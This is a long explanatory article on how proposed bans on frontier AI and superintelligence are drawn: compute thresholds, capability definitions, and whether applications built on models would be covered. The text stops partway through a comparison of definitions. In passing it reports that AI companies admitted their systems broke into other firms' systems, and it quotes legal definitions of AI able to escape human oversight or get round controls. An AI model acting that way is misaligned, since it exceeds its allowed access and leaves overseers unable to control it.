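# How bans on frontier AI development are scoped, and whether they reach applications that use AI models

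## What would a ban on frontier AI development forbid, and who has proposed one?

A ban on frontier AI development is a law or treaty that would stop companies from building AI models more capable than those that exist, either permanently or until regulators judge the next ones safe. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and only a handful of companies train them. Supporters of a ban mostly fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, and doubt that anyone could control it. Opponents worry about losing a technological race, or about a law so broad that it outlaws useful products. During 2026 legislators introduced such bills in the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the California legislature, but none is law.

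Far more people build on AI models than train them. For example, a developer might run a small search tool that finds documents relevant to a user's question, then uses a model trained by a larger company to write an answer from them. If frontier development became illegal, she could probably still run the tool under most of the proposals so far, at least with a model that already exists. But that depends on the wording, and some of it is loose enough to leave doubt.

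### From chips to a search tool

The supply chain for an AI application starts with specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, which AI companies buy or rent by the thousand and house in data centres. In training, the chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model predicts the data well. A frontier model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Engineers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs take more than 10^25 of them. Training produces a very large file of weights. In post-training, the company or someone else who has the file trains the model further so that it follows instructions or handles a particular kind of task.

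Running a finished model to get answers is called inference, and a single answer takes far less computing than training. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, that the model handles. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, and it would take five billion such answers to match one training run of 10^24 FLOP. Popular products do reach totals like that, so an inspector who knew only how much computing a data centre had done could not tell whether it was used for training or inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have inspectors begin by checking whether the chips are running existing AIs or training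 new ones.

The search tool is an application, meaning a product that uses a model for some purpose. Its developer has no copy of the model, so her software sends text to the servers of the company that trained it, and she pays by the amount of text. A system is something between a model and an application. It consists of the model and the instructions, filters and connections that make it usable. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, while GPT-4 is a model. The difference matters because drafters tend to write "system", and a court could read that word to include the software around a model as well as the model itself.

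A ban can apply at any stage of developing and releasing an AI model. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill dated 25 March 2026, would apply near the start. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress enacts a broad AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*). Other drafts would restrict training, the research that feeds into it, or companies putting finished models into service.

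A ban on training new frontier models would leave existing models and the products built on them in place. If Congress froze all frontier training tomorrow, the search tool would keep answering questions with its current model, but it would not get a better one. The freeze would not by itself require the supplier to keep that model available, and companies routinely retire old models. A ban on deploying a model could shut down the tool without binding its owner, because the supplier would have to switch the model off and every product that depends on it would stop working. Whether the owner could still run her tool therefore depends partly on what a ban forbids her to do and partly on what it forbids her supplier to do.

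### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who writes a ban has to settle what object it covers, which acts it forbids, whom it binds and what it exempts.

A ban can apply to models above a certain size, anything with a certain capability, a line of research, or a stock of chips, and one bill may cover several of these. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban some systems based on what they can do and temporarily pause work on others based on how much computation went into training them. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the threshold for the pause as 10^25 operations.

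A legislature can forbid any one of research, training, possession, funding, deployment or use without forbidding the others. Since 1996, for example, Congress has refused to fund research that destroys human embryos but has not made the research itself a federal crime. Sanders and Casar chose to ban development and deployment. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would require the government to seek a global ban that also covers operating such systems, which plausibly includes running one from day to day. California's SB 27, a bill from December 2026, does nearly the opposite. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that for a set period after a very large developer last changes a frontier model's weights, it could sell the model's services to customers but could not use the model to automate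 its own frontier research.

A small developer can start by checking whom the law binds. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early September summary of their bill, uses the broadest possible wording: "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals who break the ban face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. SB 27 binds a developer only if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A small developer with a search tool is therefore outside SB 27, but would have to read the definitions in the Sanders–Casar bill to find out whether the ban covers the tool.

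Exemptions are easy to confuse with limits on scope. A limit on scope leaves a product outside the rule from the start, whereas an exemption releases a product the rule would otherwise cover. People who rely on an exemption often have to show that they qualify. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. He was describing a limit on scope, since the pause applies only to advanced AI.

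### Rules that catch too much or too little

No rule's wording matches its purpose exactly. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is meant to prevent dangerous driving, but it also catches a careful driver doing 35 on a dry, empty road (over-inclusive) and misses someone doing 28 on black ice outside a school (under-inclusive). Legislatures accept both errors because police can measure a number and drivers can know beforehand whether they are within it. The alternative is to write the purpose itself into law, as Montana did from 1995 to 1998, when its daytime rule required drivers only to go no faster than was reasonable for the conditions. The state's supreme court struck that rule down as too vague in the case of a driver whom police had stopped at 85.

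AI bans involve a trade-off between clear rules and rules that target the danger directly. A limit on training computation is clear, but it could cover a huge model that only forecasts the weather and miss a smaller one that is good at designing pathogens. A ban on systems able to disempower humanity targets the danger directly, but developers would have to guess whether their systems are covered and could go to prison if they guess wrong. Critics have already called the Sanders–Casar bill over-inclusive. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

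### Two public appeals

The appeals before these drafts specified almost none of this. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. They said they did not mean a pause on AI development in general.

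The letter's wording makes clear that the pause would cover training, but leaves most of the scope undefined. "More powerful" might mean more training computation, higher test scores or more dangerous skills, and those measures do not always rank models in the same order. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a rival lab trying to comply with a computation limit could not have known where the limit was. The letter is also unclear about post-training. If OpenAI had improved GPT-4 by training it a little further, the result would on a plain reading have been more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop deploying or using existing models, so a search tool that used one could have kept running even if the leading labs had paused, which they did not.

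In October 2025 the same institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. The statement is a single sentence with a short preamble, which describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

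This statement defines what it would ban by an ability rather than by comparison with one company's product, and the ban would last until two conditions are met rather than for six months. It does not define "development". Companies approach superintelligence by training a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, and nobody can say in advance which training run would be forbidden. The prohibition could cover only the final step, or it could cover all frontier training at any company that has named superintelligence as its goal, which would make it about as wide as the 2023 pause. The vagueness probably helped attract signatories, since people who would disagree over any particular threshold can sign the same sentence, but it would make the prohibition hard for a court to apply.

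### The drafts and where they stand

Within a month of the statement, MIRI had a treaty text under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence and monitor large groups of chips. People could keep using current applications. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks as forgone benefits, costs to industry and financial markets, the loss of the US lead and some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these because they regard even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as intolerable. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

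Bills followed in Britain and the United States in 2026. Sanders announced his on 3 September, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Casar base their case largely on recent events. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, points to admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, around 8 September, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on both efforts.

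Two California bills were introduced on 7 December. SB 27 would slow AI research at the largest companies without forbidding it outright. SB 11 would impose what Mowshowitz (2026) calls "an outright moratorium" in *RTFB*.

| Text | Date | Sponsor | Legal status | What draws the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Open letter, no legal force | Comparison with GPT-4 |
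| *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Public statement, no legal force | The word "superintelligence" |
| Draft international agreement | November 2025 | Scher and colleagues at MIRI | Proposal, not in force | Training computation, research topics, chip clusters |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | March 2026 | Sanders, with Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | US bill, not law | Building or upgrading AI data centres |
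| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | September 2026 | Alex Sobel MP | UK private member's bill, not law | Capability to override human authorities; precursors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Sanders and Casar | US bill, not law | Capability for the ban, 10^25 operations for the pause |
| SB 27, Keeping Human Control of AI Act | December 2026 | State Sen. Josh Becker | California bill, not law | Developer's size; share of computing spent on AI research |

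The national bills are unlikely to become law. In the UK, private members' bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Some employees at leading AI companies back the Sanders–Casar bill, but it faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and shares the sponsors' worry, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

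Casar said that others, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. MIRI's own draft offers support for this objection, since Scher and colleagues estimate in it that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. The sponsors respond to the objection in the bill by directing the government to pursue agreements abroad while the domestic ban applies.

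Both federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. California's bills are at the start of a two-year session.

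## How well does a limit on training compute separate frontier models from the rest?

Several of the drafts restrict models by the number of operations that go into training them. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, with a rule of thumb:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter, or weight, for each token. About two run the token through the model, as in inference, and about four calculate how the weight contributed to the error and adjust it. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

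Those are the figures for the middle-sized model in Meta's Llama 3 family of 2024. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI training, lists 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest, with 405 billion.

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 671 billion weights would make the estimate about 18 times too high.

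An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. An H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI training, so sixteen of them running at full speed for a week perform roughly 10^22 operations. Real training runs often reach about half the rated speed. Outsiders have a harder time estimating compute because companies often don't publish the size of the model or the number of chips. Epoch AI treats its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of three and its most speculative ones to within a factor of thirty.

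The word "operation" needs a definition too. Chips can calculate with 32-bit, 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. In their draft treaty for MIRI, Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw total, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats. An earlier treaty draft, discussed below, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. AI companies now do most of their training in 16 or 8 bits, so a company could argue that hardly any of its operations count under that definition.

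### The three bands in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues sort training runs into three bands. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach the limit by accident.

For training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it starts and hand over the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. During training, the treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model, and it can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

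The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, although the technical body may authorise exceptions for things like medical technology. It also treats any unauthorised development that breaks these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer meant to build.

The ban would cover a good deal more than the frontier. Under its limit of 10^24 FLOP, Meta could train the smallest Llama 3 model with inspectors present, but the 70-billion-parameter model would be illegal because its training took six times the limit. Scher and colleagues similarly compare the limit with the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. They describe many models just over the limit as near the frontier of 2025. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or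 500 times the limit.

Scher and colleagues deliberately propose a limit below the training compute that some existing models used. They would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. They think setting the limit too high could be disastrous, and they want to leave some room for training methods to improve before models under the limit become dangerous. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since its limits forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

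The strength of this argument depends on how likely catastrophe is. Readers who accept the estimate of around a 10 per cent chance of human extinction will consider the loss of some mid-sized models minor by comparison, but those who think the risk is a thousand times lower have little reason to forbid another model like DeepSeek-R1.

The draft would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that, by its count, had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A separate limit would apply to training those models further.

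### The same number in a 2023 treaty and a higher one in the Senate

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. That draft goes much further, because it prohibits "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of these systems and makes no exception for existing models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so everyone using it would have had to stop once the treaty applied to them.

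The proposal also sets a lower threshold, at 10^21. Anyone "developing or using" a system between that threshold and the ban must show that they are following suitable safeguards, which could include outside audits and risk assessments. The owner of a search tool built on GPT-4 would have lost her model and then had to document safeguards for a smaller replacement. MIRI's draft sets its ban at the same level but would not restrict her, so for applications, the activities a ban covers mattered more than its compute threshold.

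The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) uses training compute to decide which models the government tests. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, data and weights on request. Developers could not release a system until they had complied, and they would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. However, a system would not have to pass the tests before release, and the bill would not stop developers from training larger models.

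### What a factor of a hundred changes

The Senate bill's limit of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times higher than the 10^24 FLOP limit in the two treaty drafts. If a developer rents H100 chips for $2.50 an hour each and gets half their rated speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, which a start-up with modest funding or a rich university could afford.

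Lower thresholds cover many more existing models. In mid-2025 Epoch AI had training compute estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. It found 33 models above 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 that were probably above 10^23.

| Line (FLOP) | Where a draft uses it | Known models above it, mid-2025 | Chip rental for a run that reaches it |
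|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: monitoring starts | More than 324 | $14,000 |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: limit on further training of old models | At least 324 | $140,000 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, Miotti: ban | 50 to 100 | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | Sanders–Casar bill: pause | 33 | $14 million |
| 10^26 | S. 2938: testing | 2 | $140 million |

These counts are rough and come from different lists. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are below 10^25 but might not be. Still, lowering the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 would extend the rule from a few of the richest companies to dozens of developers. The lower limit would cover two of the three Llama 3 models, none of which is above 10^26.

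But most people who build on AI are far below even a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The owner of the search tool may not train any models. If she trains a small one to rank documents, with 300 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of MIRI's limit.

### Why drafters use compute anyway

A limit on training compute has one large advantage over any test of ability because the developer knows in advance how much compute a run will use. A company works out how it will use thousands of chips before booking them for three months, so it can get legal advice before training starts, and a regulator can stop the run before the model exists. A test of ability usually has to wait until there is a model to test, and by then someone may have stolen or copied it.

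Training compute also tracks ability fairly well among models of the same generation. Epoch AI uses this relationship to estimate training compute from test scores when a company won't disclose it. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish 10^24 FLOP from 10^26, but not to determine whether a model near the limit is above or below it. Epoch AI did not test the method on reasoning models, which do a lot of computing while they answer, because their test scores may depend on training compute differently.

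*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes a widely cited 2024 analysis of compute thresholds by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. By its account, a threshold above the frontier catches new models whose abilities are hard to predict, one at the frontier may come too late for some dangerous abilities, and one below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden developers for no benefit. The 2025 paper concludes that compute works best as an initial filter to pick out models for closer evaluation.

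Sara Hooker argued in the same year that compute thresholds are shortsighted. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she holds that the relationship between compute and risk is not stable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari thinks a compute threshold is useful for finding models that might be dangerous but is not enough on its own to regulate them.

That is a reasonable defence of S. 2938, which sends models above the limit to testing, but a weaker defence of a ban. If the limit wrongly catches a harmless model under the Senate bill, the developer loses some time and has to share some secrets. Under MIRI's draft, the developer may not train the model unless the technical body grants an exception. Neither text covers a dangerous model that falls below its lowest limit.

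### The line loses its meaning as training improves

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) scores much higher than GPT-3 (2020) on a broad multiple-choice exam, although the two took about the same amount of compute to train. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year.

Estimates vary widely for how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. The best-known study, which covers 2012 to 2023, found that it fell about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on a combined index of test scores, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and the slope gives the yearly fall. The median fall is sixteenfold a year, and a weighted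 average is about sixtyfold. The post forecasts a fall of about twentyfold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says the evidence is poor. Published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, few companies disclose their compute, and some train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use. He accepts that one of his own papers may have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine. But several methods suggest that the compute needed falls several-fold each year.

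How long a limit on training compute stays useful depends on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP models with 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. At tenfold a year it would take two years, and at sixtyfold about thirteen months.

A cap on training compute might also slow gains in efficiency, if most of those gains depend on large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it extrapolates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: developers switched from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and they learned to balance the size of a model against the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger. In the experiments that Ho describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient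 as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

A drafter should not rely on this result, because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP and the result for frontier-sized models is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, and he notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scher and colleagues assume that progress would continue unless governments stopped it, so their draft restricts research as well as training.

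### Reasoning, distillation and narrow models

A developer can also get more out of a model after training, by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough conversion between the two kinds of compute, in powers of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 powers of ten of training compute, so the total is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The developer would roughly match a model trained with a thousand times MIRI's limit without breaking that limit.

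Ord's example is close to a worst case. Extra inference compute helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping after a point. Each answer would also require paying for 10,000 times as much compute. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that if dangerous uses need that much inference, they may be feasible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. But models have become able to benefit from more inference compute. Ord notes that OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

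The obvious fix is to count inference towards the limit, but this could bring applications under the rule. The limit would then depend on how people use a model, so a tool that let its model reason for longer about hard questions could be covered even if nobody retrained the model. Ord suggests a second, lower training limit for models trained to use long reasoning. That would keep the rule on developers, though he concedes that it is more complicated and has fewer bright lines.

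Developers can also stay under the limit through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability with far less training compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating a model's capabilities from the original training run. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so on a plain reading the teacher's compute would not count towards the student's total.

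A model trained by distillation mostly learns what its teacher model can already do. If nobody may train a better teacher under a ban, distillation could let small models catch up with the frontier as it stood when the ban began, but would probably not take them far past it on its own.

Leading companies do not always use the most training compute for their best models. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A limit set between the two would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5, the newer and stronger model.

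Compute limits can also catch large models with a narrow purpose. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although Epoch guessed that they belong there from the quality of their videos. Epoch also looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above that threshold and found none. This is a small problem so far at 10^25, but a lower limit would catch more of these models. Meta's Movie Gen, another video generator, took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train, which is well over a limit of 10^24.

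### Letting a regulator move the line

A fixed compute limit goes out of date, so drafters usually give someone the power to change it, though they disagree about who. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. Miotti's treaty has member states review the limit at least once a year, on the expectation that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, approves it.

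Whether a compute limit should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. A testing programme may have to raise its limit, because more companies can afford large training runs each year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data centre could do more than twenty runs the size of GPT-4's each month. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and S. 2938 would require the Department of Energy to evaluate all of them. If a ban works, no new models are trained above the limit, but those below it keep improving, so the regulator has to lower the limit.

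Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. This is a sensible way to keep a database current, but it would not work well in a ban. The threshold would rise as companies trained larger models, and a developer would have to know what its competitors were about to release to tell whether its own model was covered.

A falling limit makes it hard for companies to plan. Suppose a company has approval for a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $700,000 in chip rental on the earlier assumptions. Halfway through, the regulator lowers the limit to 3 × 10^23. The company must then abandon the run or break the law, and MIRI's article on changing the limits has no rule for runs already under way. Investors would take that risk into account well before any limit changed.

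American drug law has dealt with a similar problem, since chemists can alter a banned drug slightly to evade the law. Congress therefore lets the attorney general temporarily ban a new substance, a power the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* in 1991. The attorney general must publish a notice at least thirty days before the order takes effect. A compute law could copy this procedure and let existing training runs finish, but a regulator worried about superintelligence might not want to wait thirty days.

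Advance notice doesn't help much if the limit has to fall quickly. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, a regulator who wanted to hold ability constant would have to cut MIRI's limit from 10^24 to 10^23 after one year and to 10^22 after two. The ban would then start at the level where monitoring starts today, which is a training run that costs about $14,000. Barnett expects limits on compute to eventually stop being feasible if progress continues unabated, for example if a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a dangerous model.

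The monitoring limit would presumably fall too. If it fell at the same rate, it would reach 10^20 FLOP after two years, and the owner of the search tool would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train her small ranking model.

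## Can a ban be defined by what a system is able to do?

A limit on training compute has to fall as training methods improve, and eventually it is low enough to cover hobbyists. A ban based on ability would avoid this problem, because a threshold such as "outperforms people at nearly everything" stays the same however little compute is needed to reach it. But the law has to define the forbidden ability in words, and the choice of a single word can determine whether the ban covers only systems that nobody has built or also assistants that millions of people use.

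### "Match" or "exceed"

The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September 2026 defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

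The summary's use of "match" is unusual. As Roll Call explains, people usually call AI that equals human reasoning artificial general intelligence (AGI) and keep "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond it. The summary's wording would ban both, while the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also dated 3 September, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under a law with the summary's wording, a prosecutor could cite that statement as evidence that the ban covers Astra.

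The announcement drew criticism within hours, including from people who want regulation. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the proposal "clearly goes too far" and objected that the ban would be permanent and unilateral. He supports a federal AI agency and would accept a temporary pause, perhaps one lasting years.

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, now numbered S. 5493, about three weeks later, and press reports agree that it covers systems that exceed human performance. Stan describes a system that "beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks". The Associated Press report in Fortune also uses "exceeds", and mentions the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment. If the reports follow the text closely, the sponsors narrowed the definition in two ways. A system that only equals human performance would no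 longer be covered, and "most" would be a stricter requirement than "a broad range", which might mean a few dozen kinds of task out of thousands.

Neither version specifies which humans to compare the system with. Suppose an examiner tests an assistant on 100 cognitive tasks. It beats the average adult at 85. Compared with specialists in each task, it does better at 25, equally well at 30 and worse at 45. If "human" means the average adult, the assistant exceeds human performance on most tasks and is illegal under either version. If "human" means a specialist, it exceeds human performance on only 25 tasks but matches or exceeds it on 55, so it is illegal only under the "match or exceed" version.

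The result also depends on which tasks are on the list. If the examiner adds another 100 tasks at which the assistant does badly, it beats the average adult at only 85 out of 200, which is no longer most of them. A statute could name the comparison group and require a regulator to publish the list. The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids the choice of comparison group by requiring that AI outperform all humans, but a ban defined that way would not apply to any system until very late in AI development.

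### The same words in an earlier Senate bill

Hawley and Blumenthal had used much of this language a year before in S. 2938, the testing bill. The bill defines superintelligence by three traits, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. It must be able to match or exceed people across most domains or tasks. It must work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives. And it must have the potential to change or enhance its own functions in ways that might get around human control. The September summary treats a test similar to the first as sufficient.

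Requiring all three makes the definition in S. 2938 much narrower, but some of its other wording broadens it. The AI need only "enable a device or software" to do these things and "potentially exhibit" the capacity to change itself. The changes need only be ones that "could plausibly" defeat oversight. A lawyer could therefore argue that a system qualifies even if it has never altered itself.

Loose wording does little harm in that bill because the bill forbids nothing on the basis of this definition. Whether a developer has to take part in testing depends on training compute. The Department of Energy would use the definition of superintelligence to report to Congress on how close tested systems have come to it and to propose responses, which could include nationalisation. Sanders and Casar attach prison sentences to similar language, so the same uncertainty would have far more serious consequences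 for a developer.

### Defining superintelligence by whom it can defeat

Section 3 of the British bill, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as a system that could do "serious damage" to British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped the campaign group draft the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

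This spares a court from deciding which humans count or how many tasks make up "most". It also fits the fear behind the bill more closely, because it excludes a system that writes better poetry than anyone alive but threatens nobody. But the verbs vary widely in strength, since only a formidable system could neutralise the army, while ordinary burglars regularly circumvent the police. A system probably need not defeat all four authorities, because a plural in a British statute normally includes the singular. The definition's scope therefore depends mostly on the phrase "serious damage".

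Section 3 also lacks any word such as "autonomously". Elsewhere the same draft lists abilities as warning signs, and most of them count only if the system can exercise them "independently", with no meaningful human direction. A court could conclude that the drafters left such a word out of section 3 on purpose, in which case a system might qualify even if it acted only on a criminal's instructions.

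Sobel and ControlAI define superintelligence by what it can do in a proposed "kill switch" amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives the definition as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". More than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment, and ControlAI believes this could be the first definition of superintelligence in any law.

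The words "autonomously" and "and" make this definition narrower than section 3, since a system must be able to do all of these things, and some of them without help. The amendment would create a last-resort power rather than a ban, letting a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down during an AI emergency. The minister could look at what a system is doing, which is much easier than predicting what an untested model might do. If the search tool's supplier ran its model in one of those data centres, the tool would stop working too, whatever its own abilities.

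### Three systems against five definitions

On a fair reading, the September summary covers current general-purpose assistants because they match ordinary people at a broad range of tasks. The introduced bill may also cover them, depending on whether "human" means an average adult or a specialist.

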